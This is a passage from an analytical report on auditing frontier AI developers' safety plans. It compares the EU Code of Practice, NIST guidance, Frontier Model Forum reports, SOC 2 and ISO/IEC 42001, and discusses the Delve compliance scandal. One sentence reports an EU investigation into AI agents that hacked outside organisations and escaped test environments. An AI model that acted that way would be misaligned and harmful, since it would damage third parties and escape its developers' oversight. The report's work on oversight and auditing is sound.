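If Birch did write a plausible justification, the auditor would have to decide whether its tiers were "appropriate". The glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which is not much more specific. The framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which means going beyond best practice, and best practice is whatever is "accepted amongst providers" as working best. The standard therefore depends partly on what developers currently accept. An auditor could use it to catch a company that lags behind its competitors, but it would be less useful if all of them were too lax.

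The Code is more exact about security. Developers must define the attackers they intend to keep out, including outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. An appendix lists measures such as 256-bit encryption for stored weights and a check at least every six months on who has access to them. Developers can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. An auditor can test most of this against configuration records and access lists. The drafters could be specific here because they had decades of cybersecurity practice to draw on.

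The developer must also assess its own framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if there is reason to think the framework is failing. The assessment must cover whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. Although this is a self-assessment, it gives an outside auditor a document to challenge. For example, if a company reported no lapses in a year when its test logs show several, the auditor could ask it to explain the discrepancy.

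### The EU Code of Practice: outside evaluators and reporting

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer is exempt from outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

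An auditor can check nearly all of this, including the dates of the search, the evaluator's qualifications, and the access and time provided. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, these evaluators test models, and their role under the appendix doesn't include checking whether the company followed its framework or approving its tiers.

Commitment 8 comes closer to an audit. It requires that the board or a similar independent body receive internal assurance, and external assurance "as appropriate", about whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and provides a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibility for risk. The checklist would make good criteria for auditing governance. It can help an auditor establish whether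 someone suitable was responsible for questioning Birch's threshold, but not what that person should have concluded.

Under Commitment 7, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report contains the justification for proceeding, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain how it met one of the exceptions. The AI Office may give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 extra business days for the full report if it sends an interim version without delay. The developer must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

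After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, a developer must file a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. These deadlines are easy to check because an auditor needs only two dates and a judgment of how serious the event was.

Developers give the public less information than they give the AI Office. They publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. An auditor working under contract should therefore ask for the version sent to the AI Office, because the published summary may omit the most important reasoning.

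### What signing the Code means in law

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Developers who don't adhere to the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's FAQ.

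The Code's objectives state that adhering to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. An auditor can therefore conclude that a developer adhered to the Code, but should be wary of concluding from this that the developer complied with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to models for its own evaluations, require mitigations, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives developers until August 2, 2027 to comply for models released before August 2, 2025. An auditor should therefore check a model's release date before treating a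 gap as a breach.

The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. It began using those powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account from December 2026, reports that the first formal requests went out on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Until that is settled, an auditor can use the Code's criteria on internal testing but can't be sure how far the law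 supports them.

Enforcement means that a developer doesn't necessarily have the last word on acceptable risk. The AI Office could reject Birch's justification and require more safeguards. But that would be a decision about one company after the fact, and other auditors would still have no published level of acceptable risk to apply. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without telling them what to choose. Auditors could then compare Alder's choices with Birch's, but the taxonomy would give them no basis for preferring one to the other.

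### NIST's guidance

American developers are more likely to cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind that was first published in January 2023. It groups the work under four functions: govern (set up responsibilities and policies), map (work out the context in which a system will operate), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. That is left to the organisation and to any laws or industry norms that apply.

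NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, which suggests specific actions under each function. One is to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and use them when deciding whether to deploy. An auditor could ask whether a developer did this. Alder and Birch would both say yes, but a company that never wrote down a threshold would find it hard to do so.

Later documents deal more directly with frontier models. The second public draft of NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, published in January 2025, added material on chemical and biological misuse. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI developers on testing, published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations, covering how to design a test, run it and report the results. These practices could help an auditor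 recognise a badly run evaluation, such as one whose report omits how the testers set the model up. However, none of these documents sets a pass mark for catastrophic risk, and good measurement practice doesn't determine what score should stop a release.

Congress could give CAISI a larger role while keeping its standards voluntary. The California Assembly's committee analysis of SB 813 describes a federal discussion draft from June 2026 under which CAISI would develop "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards" and license independent verification organizations. Licensing would give CAISI some say over who may audit.

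An auditor who uses NIST's framework as criteria needs to word the conclusion carefully. "Consistent with the NIST framework" sounds like a pass, but the framework was written as guidance, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about how much of it a company has to follow. It would be safer to name the practices the auditor selected and report on each.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

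The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. During 2025 it published a series of technical reports on putting safety plans into practice, covering capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments. The reports describe how developers approach these tasks and where their approaches differ. Members aren't required to follow the reports.

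The reports matter more than their status suggests because several laws refer to industry practice. An Illinois plan must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the EU Code defines best practice by what developers accept. An auditor would naturally look to the Forum's reports for evidence of either. If they describe a step as common and Birch skipped it, the auditor has a good reason to ask why.

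The companies being audited also fund and run the body that describes the practice. Its reports are therefore weak evidence that a practice is good enough, though they may still be accurate, since developers probably know more than anyone about how these evaluations work. An auditor who relies on these reports should tell readers who wrote them.

### How much help with a biological attack is too much

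The differences between these sources are easier to see if we ask how capable a model may be at helping with a biological attack before its developer must stop the release.

The Code comes closest to an answer. Every signatory must assess four categories of risk, which are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and a category that includes biological risk. Developers must define measurable tiers for these four, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. The Code describes the biological danger as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who mean harm, or making an attack much more damaging. It doesn't define "significantly" with a number or a test result, or specify which people the model would have to help to meet that description. Alder could define its tier by help given to a science graduate and Birch by help given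 to someone with no training, and both could argue that they had measured a significant lowering of barriers.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the present rules leave developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Their evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Evaluators have also focused on ordinary public release and less consistently examined arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which may considerably change a model's biological risk. Agreeing on a threshold might therefore not be enough. If two developers adopted the same threshold but tested against different baselines, similar models could still fall on opposite sides of it.

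NIST's framework advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage those risks sufficiently. This is sensible advice, but NIST leaves the organisation to decide when a catastrophic risk is "present" and what counts as managing it.

| Source | What it offers on biological capability | Who sets the level that stops a release |
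|---|---|---|
| European standards for high-risk systems | No limit; the standards address other uses of AI | Nobody, since the question is outside their scope |
| EU Code of Practice | A duty to define measurable tiers and justify them, plus a general description of the danger | The developer, though the AI Office can intervene |
| NIST guidance | Advice to set thresholds, and to stop where catastrophic risks are present | The organisation using the guidance |
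| Frontier Model Forum reports | Descriptions of how developers approach thresholds | Each developer |

Timidity doesn't fully explain why the published standards let developers set their own limits. A useful limit has to specify whom the model helps, with what, and compared with which other tools, and those tools change every time someone releases a better model. Still, leaving the limits to developers is a choice, and auditors have to work with its consequences.

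### Whether audits should wait for standards

Some business groups see the lack of standards as a reason to hold back on audit laws. In a letter opposing AB 1405, California's bill on registering auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be "standards-based and standards-bound professionals", independent, bound by confidentiality and answerable for misconduct. The Chamber also objected to the standards commission in the June draft of SB 813. It argued that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years, and that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to cover health care, finance, infrastructure and everything else.

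The Business Software Alliance made a related objection to both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It said they would add to fragmentation by creating a Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Both groups argued that a state that requires or shapes audits too early may get poor ones, or commit companies to rules that later conflict with those elsewhere, though neither quite argued that all audits should wait until the standards are finished.

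Part of this is right, since the clean reports on Alder and Birch could mislead a customer who compared them.

Supporters of auditing argue that people learn what to standardise by doing audits. The committee analysis of SB 813 quotes Anthropic's 2024 argument that it wasn't obvious which standards to assess AI systems against, and that the way to find out was "to prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 the company was calling for mandatory testing and auditing. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that the lack of testing requirements, and of standards for who may do the testing, becomes harder to defend as systems grow more capable.

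Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote outside audits while researching what the standards for them should be. Brundage hopes to have norms in place before a crisis forces them on the industry, as has often happened in other industries. He also mentions a specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, that is writing its own standards and sees audits as a way to check compliance with them. The insurer has donated to AVERI, so it isn't a neutral example. But an insurer has a reason to care whether safeguards work because it pays for losses, and its criteria would at least come from outside the company being audited.

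JTC 21's slow progress weakens the case for waiting for an agreed standard. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, and the first one supporting the AI Act came out more than three years later, in July 2026. It covers quality management, a subject with a long history in other industries. A standard for biological capability thresholds would be harder to write and go out of date faster. If audits had to wait for one, several generations of models might be released first.

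The argument for learning by doing also has a gap. Audits of whether companies followed their own plans would teach auditors a lot about record-keeping, vague wording and missed deadlines, but very little about where a threshold should be. To learn that, someone would have to compare thresholds across companies, look at what happened to models that fell just below them, and publish enough for others to check. Illinois will require redacted reports, but companies will probably want to redact this kind of detail.

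The Chamber's letter also conflates rules on how auditors behave with agreement on how dangerous a model may be. Rules on matters such as independence, confidentiality and keeping evidence don't depend on that agreement. Accountants already have such rules and apply them to clients whose systems have little in common. A state could require AI auditors to follow similar ones now, while the argument over acceptable risk continues.

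## How SOC 2 and ISO audits use rules the client sets

Audits against rules that the client partly wrote are common outside AI. A company that runs payroll for other businesses decides how to protect their data, and an accountant then reports on whether its safeguards work. AI developers already buy two kinds of audit like this. A SOC 2 report is an American accountant's report on how a company protects the systems and data it runs for customers. An ISO certificate states that a company's way of managing a subject, such as information security or AI, meets an international standard. Both leave the client a lot of freedom as long as it meets minimum requirements set by someone else. Safety plan audits often have no such requirements for the promises that matter most.

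### When a client's own rules can serve as criteria

Accountants can't accept just any rules from a client. In the United States, the standards for attestation come from the AICPA, the national body for certified public accountants (CPAs). Attestation covers most of CPAs' reporting on matters other than financial statements. Section AT-C 105 applies to all attestation work, and section AT-C 205 applies to examinations, the most thorough kind. The AICPA based both sections on ISAE 3000, the international standard, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*.

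Under the AICPA's standards, suitable criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, according to CGMA, a publication for management accountants. Criteria are relevant if they bear on the subject of the audit, and objective if they are free from bias. They are measurable if two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach reasonably consistent results, and complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the report's users. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability and neutrality correspond roughly to the AICPA's measurability and objectivity.

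A client may write its own criteria, but the auditor then has to examine them more closely. The Journal of Accountancy explained the rule in 2001, after the AICPA revised its standards. Auditors could ordinarily accept criteria from expert groups that followed due process, for example by inviting public comment. If the criteria came from a group that didn't, the auditor had to check them for the four attributes and decline the work if they fell short. Under this rule, an auditor would have to check a safety plan that a company drafted in private the same way.

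Whether Birch's plan would pass depends on how the auditor describes the subject. If the subject is whether Birch kept its own promises, the plan is relevant almost by definition, and it can hardly be incomplete because it contains all the promises. If the subject is how well Birch controls the risk of biological weapons, the same plan probably fails, because Birch chose the threshold and a reader can't tell from the plan whether that threshold is low enough. An auditor can therefore usually make a lenient plan suitable by describing the subject narrowly. This is legitimate, but readers have to notice how narrow the subject is.

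One could object that completeness depends on what readers will use the report for, and a hospital choosing between Alder and Birch will use it to judge safety, whatever is written on the title page. The American accounting standard AT-C 205 partly addresses this. If the criteria suit only people who helped write them or can be presumed to understand them, the report must carry a warning that restricts its use to those people. But Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted version of the audit report, and such a warning would look odd on a public website.

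Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable before accepting a job must raise the problem with the party hiring them. If the problem can't be fixed, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires them to accept it, and even then they can't cite ISAE 3000 in the report. An auditor who finds the problem after accepting must consider withdrawing, and can't give a clean conclusion if they continue. The legal exception may not help much in Illinois, because the Act requires a developer to hire an auditor but doesn't require any particular firm to accept.

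ISAE 3000 also covers reports whose wording a statute prescribes. The auditor has to consider whether readers might misunderstand the conclusion and whether adding an explanation would prevent this. If no explanation would be enough, the auditor must refuse the work unless the law requires them to accept it. Illinois prescribes the substance of the conclusion more than its exact wording, but the same caution seems appropriate. A firm reporting that Birch "substantially complied" would do well to add that it didn't assess whether Birch's threshold was strict enough.

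The client also has to take responsibility for the criteria. MNCPA, the Minnesota accountants' society, says the written confirmations for an examination include a statement that the client selected the criteria and determined that they were suitable. In a similar letter from Birch, a senior person would sign a statement that the plan is a fair standard to audit against, which might make that person read it more carefully.

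According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*, the AICPA has proposed replacing AT-C 105 and 205, among other sections, for engagements from June 15, 2029. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, so the first audits there would follow the current sections.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

After settling on criteria, an auditor has to decide how much evidence to collect. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "Birch complied with its plan in all material respects". The Center for Audit Quality (2022), an association of American audit firms, describes this level of assurance as high but not absolute.

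For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and accepts a greater risk of being wrong, so the conclusion is weaker, something like "nothing came to our attention to suggest that Birch failed to comply". Under ISAE 3000, even limited assurance must raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

Suppose Birch's plan requires a completed biology evaluation before every release. An auditor giving limited assurance might read the procedure, interview the release manager, check a few places where mistakes seem likely, and investigate further only if something looked wrong. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor would have to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that they exist, which takes more than asking the staff who run them. The auditor would also have to test whether the controls had worked if they planned to rely on them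 or could not get enough evidence any other way.

The AICPA calls reasonable assurance an examination and limited assurance a review. CAMICO, which insures accounting firms, lists another type of attestation, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion or conclusion. O'Reilly's *AT-C Preface* lists a section on compliance attestation, AT-C 315, which covers compliance with laws, regulations, contracts and similar requirements. The current standards don't let accountants perform a review of that kind of compliance, so a CPA firm using them to audit a developer against section 10 of the Illinois Act would have to give reasonable assurance. A purely voluntary plan is neither a law nor a contract, so an accountant could probably offer limited assurance on it.

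A higher level of assurance makes it more certain that Birch applied its threshold consistently, but doesn't make the threshold stricter.

### SOC 2 step by step

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination uses criteria from AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023). An AICPA committee established these criteria for everyone, so the client can't choose them freely. According to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, the edition with revised guidance from 2022 was still the one available for download in November 2026.

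The client first decides which system the report will cover and which of the five categories to include. Security is the usual minimum. A company could get a report on the chat service it sells to businesses and leave out its research computers, so a reader should check the scope first.

Management then writes a description of the system. It covers the services, the main commitments to customers, the people and technology involved, and the controls, which are the specific things the company does to meet the criteria. The client has the most freedom in choosing the controls, because the AICPA's document doesn't define them (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). The document does list "points of focus", which are characteristics to consider under each criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls needn't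 address every one of them, as long as the controls materially meet the criterion.

The AICPA keeps one set of criteria for judging a client's description of its system and another for judging its controls, according to an appendix to written evidence published by the Department of Labor (2022). A client could fail for leaving an important part of the system out of its description, even if the controls it did describe were excellent.

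Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. *AT Section 101*, from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, defines an assertion as any declaration about whether the subject matter conforms to the criteria selected. Because the company commits itself before the auditor reports, it is harder for it to explain away a failure later.

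The auditor then checks whether the description is fair and whether the controls, if they worked, would meet the criteria. A *type 1* report gives an opinion on these two questions as of a single date. For a *type 2* report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often between three months and a year, and lists each test with its result. If Birch switched on a new approval system the day before the auditor arrived, it could still get a clean type 1 report, but a type 2 report would have to cover the months before the change.

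Clients write their own controls, but the auditor checks whether each control is designed well enough to meet a criterion the client didn't write, as well as whether the client carried it out. The design check stops clients from setting controls as weak as they like. A company that promised to change its passwords every ten years, and did so, could still get a bad report because the control was too weak.

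The SOC 2 criteria set a weaker minimum than they first appear to, because many of them require only that controls be sufficient for the company to meet its own objectives. Those objectives depend largely on what the company has promised customers and what the law requires of it, so a company that makes modest promises can justify modest controls, within limits. The criteria also concern the protection of systems and data, and none of them covers how much a model may help someone make a weapon.

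A SOC 2 report contains the auditor's opinion, a description of the system, the controls and, for type 2, the test results. It isn't a certificate, as a podcast accompanying the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses. Only people who know enough about the system to understand the report may use it.

### SOC 1, where management sets the objectives

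SOC 1 is closer to a safety plan audit because management writes the control objectives as well as the controls, with no fixed list comparable to the trust services criteria. SOC 1 reports cover a supplier's controls that are likely to affect its customers' financial accounts. A payroll company might set the objective of calculating payments accurately and recording all of them, then describe the checks it uses to achieve this.

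In practice, three things stop a payroll company from setting itself trivial objectives. The auditor has to consider whether the objectives are reasonable in the circumstances. The report's purpose also narrows the choice, since payroll errors can affect a customer's accounts in a limited number of ways. Finally, the main readers are the customers' own auditors, who need the report for their work. If the payroll company left out accuracy, these auditors would notice and either ask for more information or test the payments themselves.

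Few readers of a plan audit both rely on it and have the expertise to judge its objectives. A hospital can't run its own biology evaluation on Birch's model to fill a gap in the plan, and may not know the gap exists. Other developers and government testers could probably judge the objectives, but they don't depend on the report the way a customer's auditor depends on a SOC 1 report. This suggests that client-set objectives are tolerable when expert readers have their own reasons to reject weak ones.

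### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard covers companies that build frontier models as well as those that only use a chatbot to answer customers' questions, so it has to leave many decisions to the company.

The company sets its own AI risk criteria, which must distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses its risks with a method that should give consistent and comparable results, and decides how to treat each one. It must also assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society. A frontier developer would be expected to consider misuse of its model in this last step, but the standard doesn't mention a particular level of help with biological weapons, or any level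 at which the developer must stop.

Next, the company selects controls. Annex A of the standard lists 38, such as documenting data, testing systems before deployment, keeping event logs and letting people report concerns. The company checks its selection against this list for necessary controls it has overlooked, and it can add others. It then writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding controls. A risk assessment showing that the company doesn't need a control can be an acceptable reason to exclude it. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

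The minimum requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 are therefore mostly steps the company must take. Birch couldn't pass a competent audit if it had done no risk assessment, or if it had dropped testing from its statement without giving a reason. But if Birch defined acceptable risk generously and applied that definition carefully, the auditor would have little basis in the standard for objecting.

### What the certificate attests

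An ISO certificate comes from a certification body, a company that audits others. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, governs how these bodies work. They must be impartial, so they cannot certify a management system they recently helped design. Auditors carry out the initial audit in two stages, checking first whether the documents and the company are ready, and then whether the system works in practice. Someone outside the audit team decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year in between.

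According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification demonstrates that a management system meets the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. The company sets its own policy and objectives, so this part of the assurance is much like a plan audit. The standard also forbids a company from using the certification mark in a way that implies a product conforms, so a developer may advertise a certified management system but shouldn't present its model as certified.

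ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. These rules make it less likely that an auditor with no knowledge of AI will certify an AI company. They don't set an acceptable level of risk, because they govern auditors and don't change ISO/IEC 42001's requirements.

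National accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies. Any company can call itself a certifier and sell certificates, so customers should check whether the issuer is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically.

AI developers have been quick to get these certificates. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had one covering four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had accredited certification for its AI management system, half a year before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. OpenAI has had SOC 2 type 2 reports on its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. These certificates and reports are reasonable evidence of organised management and of care with customers' data. But none of them is an audit of the developer's safety plan, though a buyer who sees the badges on a developer's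 website could easily think so.

### One promise in three audits

Suppose Birch promises: "Only staff who need access to our model weights have it. We review the list once a year and remove anyone who no longer needs access." In February an engineer moves from research to sales, but Birch doesn't remove her access until its annual review in December. Birch has done exactly what it promised, even though a salesperson could have stolen the weights at any time in those ten months.

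In a SOC 2 examination, Birch's promise would be one of its controls. The trust services criteria on access require a company to grant, change and remove people's access according to their roles, and to consider limiting it to what they need. The auditor would ask whether an annual review can achieve this, and would probably find that it can't for something as valuable as model weights. The 2022 points of focus also encourage companies to consider access by contractors, vendors and service accounts, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). Birch's promise mentions only staff, so an auditor would also ask about these other kinds of access. This assumes that the system covered by the report includes the weights. If Birch limited the report to its customer database, the auditor might never see the problem.

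An ISO auditor would more likely assess the promise under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, because the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 don't specifically cover who can copy a model's weights. ISO/IEC 27001's control on access rights requires a company to review and remove access according to its own policy, so an annual review isn't automatically a failure. The auditor would have to go through Birch's risk assessment. If Birch rated theft of the weights as a severe risk but addressed it with only one check a year, the rating would be hard to reconcile with the annual review, and the auditor could record a nonconformity. If Birch rated the risk as low, it would have to defend the rating, but it might succeed.

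An auditor who works only from Birch's safety plan would confirm that the review took place, that someone compared the list with people's jobs, and that the engineer lost her access in December. The auditor would give a clean conclusion because the ten months weren't a departure from the plan, but might mention them in a private letter to management.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Audit against the plan alone |
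|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the promise | Birch | Birch | Birch |
| What the promise has to satisfy | The AICPA's criteria on access | Birch's risk assessment and policy, within a process the standard requires | Nothing outside the plan |
| Likely result for the annual review | A finding that the control's design is inadequate | A nonconformity if it conflicts with Birch's own risk rating | Compliant |
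| What an outsider can read | The control, the auditor's tests and the results, if Birch shares the report | Usually a certificate and its scope | Whatever report Birch agrees to publish, or the law requires |

A plan audit would have a minimum standard for this promise if the auditor also applied the EU Code of Practice. Birch would then have to show that its annual review achieved as much as the Code's six-monthly check.

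Finding a minimum standard for Birch's biological weapons threshold is much harder. An AI version of the trust services criteria could follow SOC 2's structure, with an outside committee setting the outcomes and each developer choosing its methods. Someone would still have to write the criterion. "The developer sets thresholds sufficient to meet its objectives" would be easy to agree on, but both Alder and Birch would meet it.

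### When auditors don't do the work

Strong minimum requirements are useless if the auditor doesn't check whether the client meets them. By early 2026, senior accountants were publicly warning that this was happening with SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for an examination, some of which promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. The software can be useful because it pulls evidence directly from a client's systems, so nobody has to collect screenshots. But most vendors aren't CPA firms and can't sign a report. Some refer clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, with marketing that alludes to thousands of reports a year.

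Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the journal that any five reports from such an operation would be identical except for the client's logo. The accountants also worried about examiners who rely too much on asking the client whether a control works. They had a commercial interest in these criticisms because the cheap reports undercut their own. The vendors argue that their tools make the examinations more accessible and efficient.

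The AICPA nevertheless responded by changing how it supervises firms. US accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect samples of their work. New York requires this of every firm that provides attest services, and its legislature ended an exemption for small firms in 2017 (New York State Education Department, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA told reviewers in May 2026 that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may need to compare about five files from different partners. If a firm used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, its work doesn't meet the professional standards.

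An auditor's arrangements with software vendors can also compromise the auditor's independence. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns about contracts that limit an auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. Much the same concern would arise if an AI developer required its auditor to work only through a dashboard the developer controlled.

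The best-known case of 2026 concerns Delve, a startup that sold AI-powered help with SOC 2 and other compliance work and had reached a valuation of $300 million. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that an anonymous author who claimed to be a former client accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were shells for foreign certification mills. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds allegations that the company's audit reports were identical and that it fabricated evidence of security controls. Delve's founders denied wrongdoing and called the anonymous posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

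News coverage confirms the commercial damage better than the alleged fraud. *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a TechCrunch story reposted by UDLAP, reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory and that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the two had "parted ways". Inc. reports that several clients announced moves to rival platforms. The claims about fake reports and fabricated evidence still come from the anonymous author. The explanation about templates is somewhat plausible, since SOC 2 reports on similar companies will share a lot of wording, but identical test results would be much harder to explain.

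If the allegations are true, the AICPA's criteria were unchanged, but clients received reports on audit work that nobody had properly done. Unlike a lenient plan, this failure couldn't have been fixed with stricter criteria. Alder and Birch's auditors did honest work and comparing the reports was still misleading, so more diligent auditing wouldn't have helped. A system for auditing safety plans has to guard against both problems, and a clean report doesn't show which of them is present.

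Plan audits may also be harder to police than SOC 2 audits. People became suspicious of template SOC 2 reports because they could compare several side by side, and peer reviewers now do this deliberately. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, each with its own plan, and an auditor may have just one or two of them as clients, so a reviewer who wanted to compare five files from different partners probably wouldn't find five. If the auditor isn't an accounting firm, the accountants' peer review system doesn't apply to it.

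## Checking whether a plan is precise enough to audit

Before seeing any evidence, an auditor needs to determine which sentences in Birch's safety plan are specific enough to violate, and settle the rest of the audit criteria.

### Listing and sorting the commitments

After establishing which version applied on which dates, the auditor goes through the whole plan, including tables, footnotes and appendices, and copies each commitment word for word onto its own line. Some passages contain more than one commitment and need splitting. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, models undergo automated tests before deployment, and staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee. The tests and the report go on separate lines because OpenAI could run the tests and never write the report.

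The list also has to cover documents the plan depends on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's plan under SB 53, leaves incident handling to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. An auditor needs to see that document to test whether OpenAI follows it.

The auditor then marks each line as a duty, an intention or a description. A duty commits the developer to do something or refrain from it. An intention expresses a hope, such as OpenAI's line that the SAG "will strive to" recommend targeted measures. A description states how things are or what the company is free to do. The Frontier Governance Framework's line that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts is a description, since no conduct could breach it.

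The verb doesn't always show whether a sentence is a commitment. "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" could be a promise, or it could describe what the company was doing when it wrote the sentence. OpenAI says one purpose of the document is to record its "current technical and organizational processes", which would help a company argue for the second reading. The auditor should agree with the developer at the outset that present-tense statements about safety practice count as duties unless the text marks them otherwise. That seems the fairer default, since a legal duty to comply with a plan would mean very little if the plan contained only descriptions.

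Some duties also require less than they seem to. OpenAI undertakes to "determine whether to update" its report on its most capable models every six months. A dated note concluding that no update was necessary would satisfy this commitment, so the auditor's list should record it as a duty to decide whether to update.

### Five questions for each duty

For each duty, the auditor asks who has to act and when, what triggers the duty, how to measure whether the company met it, and what record the company should have kept.

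OpenAI's promise to test its models does well on all five. Staff must test every model covered by the framework before it is deployed, and compare the scores with "indicative thresholds" the company set beforehand. Their report to the SAG is the record. An auditor could list the year's releases, ask for the report on each one and compare its date with the release date. The least precise part is the word "covered", because the SAG decides which models are covered in ambiguous cases. The auditor would want to see those decisions too, including the ones that left a model out.

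An auditor can check a duty even when it requires judgement. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and an outsider who repeated the assessment couldn't expect to reach the same answer. But OpenAI also promises to document the decision and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group. An auditor can check that the group had the report, reached a decision before the release and recorded its reasons, without judging whether the decision was good.

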